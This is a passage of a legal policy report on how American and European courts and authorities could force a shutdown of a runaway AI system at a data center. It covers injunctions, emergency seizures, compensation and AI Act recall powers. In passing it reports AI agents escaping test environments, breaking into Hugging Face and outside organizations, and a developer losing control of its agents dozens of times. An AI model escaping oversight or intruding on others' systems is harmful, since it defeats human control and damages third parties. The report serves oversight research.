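An American judge can order a data center operator or a developer to switch off an AI system, on the day of the request if the danger is immediate. The plaintiff needs the right to sue, a legal claim and evidence of harm, and the test case is weakest on evidence. Judges can also cancel a shutdown ordered by a president or agency, but this has often taken weeks, and the machines could stay off in the meantime.

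Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown, but warn that an order against an unwilling operator would take time. Perez found 241 incidents in which someone halted a harmful AI system, and courts ordered the halt in 41 of them. Those 41 cases come from several countries, and 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or administrative law.

### Temporary restraining orders and injunctions

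The fastest civil order is a temporary restraining order. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue one without notifying the other side if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain in writing why the judge should not require notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for the same period.

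In the test case, officials have already been arguing with the developer, so a judge would probably call the developer's lawyers to a hearing the same day. The best reason to keep the application secret would be a risk that the developer would send the weights abroad, or that the AI system could learn of it by reading the developer's email.

A longer halt requires a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant only after notice to the other side. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about Navy sonar, the Supreme Court set out four requirements. The applicant must be likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The balance of hardships must favor the applicant, and the order must be in the public interest.

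The requirement that irreparable harm be "likely" makes it hard to get an order to prevent a rare catastrophe. The Court held that a possibility of such harm is not enough. Officials who see a 5 percent chance of disaster may have an excellent policy reason to stop a system, but a judge could agree that disaster is possible and still refuse the order. The government would have a stronger case if it argued that the harm has already begun because nobody controls the system, and supported this with logs or testimony from the developer's engineers.

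State courts apply their own tests, and some are easier for officials to meet. In California, if a public body sues under a law that provides for injunctions and shows it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

### Who could sue

The Justice Department needs a legal claim to ask for an injunction, and danger alone is not enough. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the most obvious computer-crime law, does not clearly give it one. The Act lets prosecutors bring criminal charges and lets injured private parties seek injunctions, but it has no equivalent provision for civil suits by the department. Prosecutors have instead relied on statutes that let them ask a court to stop fraud or illegal interception of communications.

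| Plaintiff | Possible claim | Difficulty in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Fraud or illegal interception | Officials have evidence of neither |
| Justice Department | Obstruction of interstate commerce, under *In re Debs* (1895) | The precedent is old and concerned a rail strike |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Fits broken safety promises better than an emergency |
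| State attorney general | Public nuisance or consumer protection | Must show a danger to the state's public |
| Injured company | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or trespass to its computers | Nobody has yet reported an intrusion |

A company such as Hugging Face would have a much stronger claim than the government has in the test case, because it could show actual damage. It would still have to address intent, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers, and a developer could say that it never told its system to do so. That defense would weaken each day the developer kept the system running after learning of the intrusions.

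A public nuisance claim avoids much of the argument about intent. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as safe streets or clean water. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends. In 2017 a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim over lead paint. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not apply nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. An AI system attacking hospitals from a known building would resemble a traditional nuisance more closely than lead paint or opioids did.

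### What the order would bind

A federal injunction binds the defendant, its employees, and anyone who knows of the order and actively helps the defendant break it. It is unclear whether a cloud company actively helps if it just keeps renting chips to the defendant, so the plaintiff should name the cloud company as a defendant too. Because an injunction binds people rather than places, a judge with authority over an American developer could also order it to switch off copies of its model that it controls near Frankfurt, if the underlying claim covers them.

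A judge can enforce the order by holding a disobedient company in contempt, fining it for each day of delay and jailing executives until they comply. But the order's wording matters. When a court told Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the court held it in contempt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for conduct that violates an injunction's "spirit" but isn't mentioned in its text, Perez reports. A shutdown order should therefore specify whether it covers training, running the model, and copies at other sites.

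Courts and agencies can also order a developer to delete its models, which goes further than a halt. Perez describes a 2021 Federal Trade Commission order that required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with improperly obtained data. But Everalbum itself certified that it had complied, and weights are easy to copy, so this remedy would be poorly suited to a developer that had resisted a shutdown.

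### Botnet takedowns and warrants

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The Justice Department sued the unknown operators of a botnet called Coreflood on April 11, 2011, and a federal judge in Connecticut granted a temporary restraining order the next day. The order let the government run substitute servers that sent a stop command to the malicious program on infected American computers. Investigators also obtained warrants for five control servers and 29 internet domain names.

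A court can realistically issue an order within a day when the applicants bring a complete file and nobody appears for the other side. That day doesn't include preparation, and Coreflood had already been operating for nearly a decade. Perez writes that, for botnet orders in general, a fast judge can't remove the time needed to detect a threat and find a way to stop it. A developer with good lawyers would contest the facts, and a decision on a preliminary injunction might then take one to three weeks, though a judge could order a short halt while considering it.

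Such cases remain common. In October 2026 Microsoft announced that it had obtained an American court order to seize and redirect domains used by three phishing services (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*). The next month federal authorities said they had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*). Both operations took infrastructure away from criminals, and neither closed the premises of a legitimate company that wanted to keep operating.

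A criminal warrant can be as fast as a restraining order, because a magistrate judge can approve one by telephone and the target gets no hearing beforehand. Investigators need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a crime has occurred and that the place or property is connected to it. Federal rules let them seize property used to commit a crime as well as evidence. This helps with a shutdown, because an offer to copy the data would not rebut the claim that the machines were used to commit the crime.

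In the test case, officials have no crime to describe. If the system had hacked into hospitals and the developer had knowingly let it continue, a judge might let officials seize the servers that held its weights. A warrant for every chip in the building would be much harder to justify, because the cloud company is innocent and chips elsewhere could run a copy.

### California's suit against OpenAI

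On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public information.

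Bonta relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state also wants $2,500 for each proven violation of the competition law (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). Neither source mentions a request to close a data center.

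OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards. The court has not ruled on the allegations. Bonta filed four months after the attack, so the case is an attempt to change how OpenAI tests its models rather than an emergency measure. But if a judge agreed that the testing was a nuisance, the judge could order OpenAI to suspend testing until it had fixed the safeguards, which would set a precedent for faster requests.

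Other states could bring similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on June 1, pleading public nuisance and asking for an injunction (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more attorneys general filed separate suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The broadest request comes from four nonprofits, which sued five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI) in San Francisco on November 12 and asked the court to halt the development and release of new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' own warnings of catastrophe and on repeated unauthorized intrusions by their agents.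 Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult for groups worried about a future disaster. Even if the nonprofits won, a ban on new models would leave existing ones running.

### The steel seizure case

When the government orders a shutdown itself, the company is the one that sues. The leading case on presidential power in an emergency is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a national strike was due to begin. Truman feared the strike would cut off weapons production.

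A judge refused the companies a temporary restraining order the next day. On April 30 another judge granted a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court suspended it within hours. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and ruled 6 to 3 on June 2 that Truman's order was unlawful. By then the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks.

Truman had not relied on any statute. Two laws, including the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, allowed him to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had also rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes.

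Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became more influential than the majority's. He wrote that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and described three situations.

| What Congress has done | Strength of the president's claim | Example of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | Strongest | Diverting a data center to a real defense program under the DPA |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Halting a system hours from causing mass deaths, with no law on the subject |
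| Expressly or implicitly opposed it | Weakest | Closing fiber lines without a state or threat of war |

A shutdown order that relies on a statute is legally safe only if the statute covers it. If a judge decided that "allocate" in the Defense Production Act does not include ordering chips to be left idle, the order would lack congressional authorization. The Supreme Court's tariff decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* shows that judges may read even an emergency statute narrowly.

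Without a statute to rely on, the president would argue that Congress never considered a runaway AI system and so left the question open. Justice Tom Clark's separate opinion in the steel case helps this argument, because he thought a president could act alone in a grave emergency but had to follow Congress's procedures where they existed. The developer would answer that Congress did consider whether the government could take private plants, and that it let the DPA's requisition power expire and later repealed it. This answer is strong against a seizure of the site but weaker against a short order to stop one system. In the test case, where the danger is disputed and officials have time to go to court, the president would probably lose with either order.

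### The drilling moratorium

Agencies are in a stronger position than Truman was because they normally act under a statute, but a judge can still find their reasons inadequate. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, the Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the industry, sued along with other companies. On June 22, less than four weeks after the moratorium began, a federal judge in Louisiana enjoined the moratorium.

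According to Perez, the judge called the order a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect on July 12. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because the injunction had covered only the first order. If a court blocks an order because its reasoning is poor, the government can therefore issue a new order with better reasons and stop the activity again.

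The case suggests that a rushed halt to all large AI training runs would be hard to defend in court. An order against one site, backed by findings about the system running there, should be easier to defend. The moratorium also did harm that courts could not reverse. According to research that Perez cites, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

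### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The suits over the Pentagon's supply-chain label show that two courts can reach opposite results in one dispute. Defense Secretary Hegseth formally determined on March 3, 2026, that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

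In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on the use of AI. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2 to 1. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

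Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

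If the September ruling stands, it will help the government defend urgent action taken without notice. But the label restricts only what the Pentagon and its contractors may use, and judges would give the government more freedom in choosing what to buy than in closing a private business. The California ruling may matter more for a shutdown. If the developer had publicly criticized the administration, it would search officials' messages and speeches for evidence that they wanted to punish it. Officials would be safer if engineers recorded the technical evidence before anyone made a political statement.

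### What the government might owe

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. How much the government might owe depends heavily on whether it takes over the site or only forbids its use.

If the government takes possession of the building or chips, even briefly, it will normally have to pay. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover losses from its operation of a coal mine it had seized to avert a wartime strike. An order that leaves the owner in possession is a regulation, and it counts as a taking only if it goes too far. Courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A claim over a one-week stop order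 would therefore be hard to win, although a company could argue that the government had made it alone bear the cost of protecting everyone.

In an emergency, the government may not have to pay even for property it destroys. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), oil companies received nothing for facilities in Manila that the US Army had demolished to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. A federal appeals court covering Texas used similar reasoning in 2023 to deny federal compensation to a woman after police wrecked her house while pursuing an armed fugitive. Both emergencies were obvious at the time. The cloud company in the test case would argue that the government had only a disputed belief that there was an emergency, and that an innocent business should not pay for the government's mistake.

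Abilene has 255,000 H100-equivalents at 288 megawatts, which scales to about 265,600 at 300 megawatts. The site's lost revenue for a week is roughly that number multiplied by 168 hours, the hourly rental price per chip and the share of chips that customers are using.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips rented | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2 | $3 |
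| Lost revenue in one week | $54 million | $89 million | $134 million |

The central figure is a little over 1 percent of what Abilene cost to build. It excludes the developer's lost sales to its own customers, which could be larger. The company would save about $2.5 million in electricity, assuming full load and a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. If the rental contract required the developer to pay whether or not it could use the chips, the developer would bear much of the loss instead of the cloud company.

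The government might not owe this amount. For a temporary taking, courts usually award the property's fair rental value, which for rented chips might be close to lost revenue. They rarely add a customer's lost profits. If a court found the shutdown illegal, it could cancel the order, but the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't allow damages against the federal government. That finding might even weaken a claim for compensation, because a taking generally requires an act the government had authority to perform.

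A private plaintiff that obtains a restraining order from a federal court must usually post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. The federal government doesn't have to. At the central estimate, a 14-day halt of the whole site would cost about $178 million in revenue. A judge could set the security much lower, but a hospital seeking the closure might still be unable to afford it.

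## Can the European Union itself order a shutdown?

The European Union has no general power to close a data center. Its executive, the European Commission, can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power applies to the product, like the power to take an unsafe toy off the market, and does not cover the building, the chips or the electricity supply. If the test site stood near Frankfurt, officials would need to use German law to close it.

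### The power to recall a model

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 distinguishes general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, from AI systems, the products that companies build on them. Only the Commission supervises the models, through its AI Office. The Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It therefore applies to an American developer with European customers even if the developer has no European office.

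Developers' duties under the AI Act began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary by examining its source code. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), it can also request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to take steps to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The article sets no further condition for asking the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

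Read literally, the law would let the Commission recall a model without evaluating it first. The developer would object that legislators can't have meant to require less proof for the harshest measure than for a milder one. A court might well agree, so the Commission would be safer doing at least a short evaluation first.

A developer that ignores a request under article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with yearly sales of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, which would probably take months. The Act doesn't let officials enter the site and switch off the model themselves.

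It is also unclear what a developer must do to recall a model, because article 3(16) defines recall only for AI systems. Recalling a system means getting it back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling its use. If the same meaning applied to models, a recall would force the developer to cut off its European customers. But it would not clearly stop the developer from using the model internally, training a successor, or running the model near Frankfurt for customers in America.

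### AI systems already in use

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on the national market. The power extends to systems that customers already have, because a recall can include disabling them.

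Article 82 adds a power over high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. As Perez notes, they must have a "stop" button or similar procedure. This design requirement doesn't establish who may order its use.

These national powers would be of little use in the test case. A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble) reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial database of EU law, limits the procedure to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that violate transparency rules. An AI agent that writes software or does research might not fall into any of these categories. The orders also bind what the Act calls "operators", such as a system's developer, importers and business users, and a cloud company that only rents out chips is not an operator.

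A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took most of the remaining cases away from national authorities. Its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, give the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model, including the company's own use of them. In the test case, a German authority would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office could take up to four months to answer. The German authority would keep its power over outside users, such as a hospital that had licensed the system.

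The same amendment gives the AI Office a stronger power than article 93 does. The office can apply the corrective measures in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to the systems it supervises, and these include "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". Legislators were thinking of goods such as faulty chargers, but an order to make an AI system inoperable would be very close to a shutdown order. The AI Office would first have to show that the system fell within the Act and either presented a risk or broke the Act's rules. The order would still bind only the developer, which in the test case has already refused to stop.

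### The shortest lawful time

The Act's deadlines look slow, but most of them are maximums or can be waived in an emergency.

| Step | Period in the law | In an urgent case |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between the AI Office and a model developer | None, because the talks are optional | The AI Office can skip them |
| Hearing the company before an order | At least 10 working days | Officials can skip the hearing if health, safety or similar interests make the order too urgent |
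| Company's time to correct a system under article 79 | At most 15 working days | The authority can set a shorter deadline |
| Objections from other authorities to a national ban | Three months, or 30 days for prohibited uses of AI | The ban already applies |

If the emergency were well documented and a draft were ready, the Commission could probably issue a recall request within a day or two. Without the urgency exception, the hearing alone would take two weeks. A national authority acting under article 79 would need longer, because it must evaluate the system and give the company a chance to correct it before imposing its own ban. The authority might be able to act in three or four days if it set a one-day deadline. At the normal pace, the hearing and the correction period could add five weeks to the evaluation.

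A developer could challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court. The challenge would not suspend the decision automatically, though the court's president could suspend it within days.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first inquiries under these powers have moved much more slowly. They concern OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring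 of how customers use models. On October 9 the Act's scientific panel, which can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. The Commission had therefore held its new powers for about four months without opening a formal case or requesting a recall. Neither incident was still under way, so officials had less reason to hurry than they would in the test case.

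### Models that nobody has released

Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. These exemptions matter for OpenAI because it found in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

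*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The developers' best argument is that the Act treats models and systems differently. It covers a system once someone puts it into service, which can include the developer's own use, but it covers a model only once the developer places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market.

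The main argument that the Act covers models used internally relies on recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into the developer's own AI system and puts that system into service. Developers normally do this when they use a model internally, because a model needs tools and access to code before it can do useful work. Pistillo also points out that excluding such models would be odd, because the Act would then cover weaker systems but not some of the most capable ones.

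The exemption for scientific research is probably narrow. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On that reading, the exemption would cover a model deliberately trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception, but not a system that helps build the developer's next commercial model.

The Commission therefore has a good argument when a developer's staff already rely on an unreleased model for everyday work, but a weaker one when the model has only run in tests. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover agents loose on the internet. But the Act seems to use that phrase to mean planned trials, and neither company planned for its agents to escape.

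In the test case, the Act would probably apply if the developer already sold access to its newest system in Europe. If the system were still in testing, the developer could contest the Commission's authority before anyone discussed the danger.

### Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure laws

The NIS2 directive of 2022, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires cloud and data center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. National authorities enforce it through national laws, and they can give large companies binding instructions on preventing or remedying an incident. They must normally share their preliminary findings with the company and give it time to reply, but they can skip this if it would delay immediate action. An authority could therefore issue an instruction within a day.

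Legislators wrote NIS2 to keep services running, and none of its provisions expressly authorizes a compulsory shutdown. An authority could still plausibly tell a cloud company to disconnect servers that an AI system was using to break into hospital networks, because the company's duties include limiting the effect of incidents on other services. This argument is weaker in the test case, where nobody has reported an intrusion and the cloud company's own security may be intact.

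If a company ignores its instructions, the authority can seek a temporary suspension of the certification or authorization for the company's services. This may not close a data center, which may not need any such authorization to operate. The local authority may also be unable to act alone, because cloud and data center companies answer to the member state where they have their main EU establishment. For an American company, that is often Ireland, so a German authority might have to ask its Irish counterpart to act against a site near Frankfurt.

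The Critical Entities Resilience directive, also from 2022, protects essential services against physical threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. It lets authorities inspect companies and order them to correct breaches. But article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from these provisions, so the directive gives no authority over a data center unless a member state has chosen to go further. Electricity suppliers are fully covered, but their duty is to keep supplying power.

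The EU's internal market emergency regulation, which has applied since May 2026, gives the Commission no power to stop a service. Legislators adopted it after member states closed borders and restricted exports during the COVID-19 pandemic, and it restricts some of the barriers that governments might put up in an emergency. Once the member states' governments have activated its emergency mode through the Council of the EU, the Commission can ask companies to prioritize orders for crucial goods and services, but the companies may decline.

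### Why emergency action remains national

The EU has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty, and these do not include command of the police or a general power to take property in an emergency. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State".

In *Privacy International* (2020), a case about British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose did not by itself make EU law inapplicable. A government must still justify an order that interferes with rights under EU law.

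Two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union give governments more freedom to act, but only in narrow circumstances. Article 346 lets a state take measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with the arms trade. A commercial data center would not normally qualify, even if the army were a customer. Article 347 covers war, a serious threat of war and serious internal disturbances. It requires governments to consult each other so that their emergency measures do not disrupt the common market.

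In 1994, Greece relied on what is now article 347 to impose an embargo on its northern neighbor, now North Macedonia. The Commission sued, but the Court refused to suspend the embargo while the case was pending. Greece lifted it the next year, and the Court never ruled on whether the embargo was lawful. A government that closed a data center during a real security crisis could likewise expect its order to stay in force for at least a few months.

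The AI Act gives the developer another argument against a national order. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The developer could argue that Germany must therefore leave action against the developer's system to the AI Office. Germany would reply that article 2(3) preserves national powers over national security. That reply is strong if the system threatens the power grid, but weaker if officials are worried about ordinary harm to consumers.

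### Limits on a national order

The EU's free movement rules protect businesses that operate across its internal borders. If Germany closed a data center run by an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary could rely on these rules, although the American parent mostly could not. Governments may restrict free movement to protect public security, but the threat must be genuine and serious, and the order must be proportionate, meaning it goes no further than necessary.

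In *Omega* (2004), the Court of Justice upheld a Bonn police order against a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other, even though it affected a British equipment supplier. The Court noted that the police had banned only games with human targets. By the same reasoning, an order to stop one AI system would be easier to defend than an order to close a data center that also serves banks and hospitals.

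The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom, protects the property of individuals and companies, including foreign companies. A government may control how a company uses its property if the law allows it and the order strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the company's interests. If the government takes the property outright, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. A short stop order would therefore cost the government less than a requisition, as it would in the United States.

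The company must also be able to challenge the order in court, although the hearing can come after the order takes effect. In *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that regulators may sometimes need to close a bank without warning. It still ruled against Bulgaria because the national courts had held that they could not review the central bank's finding of insolvency. A German court would likewise have to examine for itself whether officials had good evidence that the developer had lost control.

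Article 15 of the Convention lets a government suspend some of these protections, including property rights, during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". A disputed loss of control at one data center would probably not qualify.

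## Can a European government take control of a technology company overnight?

European authorities have come close twice. In April 2022 Germany's economy ministry put a Russian-owned gas company under a trustee three days after the owner announced it was abandoning the company. In October 2025 a Dutch court suspended the chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia about a day after his fellow directors asked for help. But in both cases the authorities wanted to keep the company running, and most of the laws involved are hard to use to shut down a data center.

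### The Dutch Goods Availability Act

The Dutch parliament passed the Goods Availability Act in 1952. In its explanatory memorandum, the government said it wanted to prevent the loss of goods the country would need to fight a war. The original text, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (Staatsblad, 1952), applied in war, the danger of war and related exceptional circumstances. A 1996 law, *Invoeringswet Coördinatiewet uitzonderingstoestanden* (Staatsblad, 1996), shortened this condition to "exceptional circumstances", and parliament later loosened it again.

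Today any minister may issue an order if they judge it (in translation) "necessary to ensure that goods remain available in preparation for emergencies". When members of parliament asked the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, which emergency he had in mind for Nexperia, he replied that a serious threat to economic security could count, and that the emergency need only be conceivable (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Karremans, 2025). On that reading, the condition is about as easy to meet as any in this report.

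Article 2 of the 1952 text lets a minister forbid or require changes to a good, its location or the way its holder uses it. The minister can also forbid the holder to consume or process the good without permission, or require proper maintenance. An order takes effect when an official delivers it to the holder. If that is impossible, the official can leave it with the local mayor.

### The order against Nexperia

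Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech has controlled it since 2019. The ministry's timeline, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025), shows how quickly the government moved.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 18 | The ministry hears that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, is moving money and technology to a foreign company he controls |
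| September 25 | Karremans decides in principle to intervene |
| September 30 | He issues the order, after contacting the prime minister and other ministers |
| October 1 | Several Nexperia directors petition the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam |
| October 4 | China restricts exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites |
| October 6 and 7 | The court holds its hearing and then takes control of nearly all the shares |

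The legal process therefore took five days. It could have been much shorter, because the 1952 Act requires only the agreement of the economics minister, who issued this order himself. General Dutch administrative law also lets a minister skip a hearing in urgent cases. Karremans told parliament that he had involved few people because a leak could have triggered the transfers he feared. The public learned of the order only on October 12.

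The order forbade changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). It was the first use of the Act since 1952. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that Karremans could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia. He did not take over its management. In his November letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), Karremans compared the state's role to a supervisor's and rejected reports that the state had seized control. He added that normal production at every factory could and had to continue.

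The order also extended to factories abroad, but only through the head office's control of its subsidiaries, so it depended heavily on the board's cooperation, the minister explained in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (Karremans, 2025). He contacted Germany and the United Kingdom early, partly to arrange supervision at Nexperia's plants there. He had no influence in China, where Nexperia lost control of five subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026).

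On November 19, after 50 days, Karremans suspended the order. China had begun to allow exports again, talks were going well, and Nexperia showed no sign of resuming the conduct that had worried him. The company still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. He said in December that the government was keeping the order in reserve, but it was set to expire at the end of September 2026, after one year, unless he extended it.

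### The Enterprise Chamber

The Enterprise Chamber, part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, went much further than the minister. It can investigate a Dutch company when there are well-founded reasons to doubt that the company is being run properly, and it can impose temporary measures before the investigation starts. It suspended Zhang on October 1 or 2 (the ministry's documents give both dates). After the hearing, it kept him suspended, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator.

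The Dutch government says it did not start this case, which its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) calls an ordinary company-law procedure, separate from the order. But the state joined the proceedings and supported the directors' requests, because a board without Zhang would be more likely to obey the order. In practice, therefore, the minister's veto and the court's change of management reinforced each other.

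The court's measures have outlasted the minister's active use of his power. In November 2026 court-appointed officials were still overseeing Nexperia and looking for investors (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). That month the court ordered further protection against interference by Wingtech (Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026)). It told Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in Chinese courts or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). An advocate general, who independently advises the Dutch Supreme Court, has recommended that it let five earlier Nexperia rulings stand (Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*).

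### Can a supply law stop a data center?

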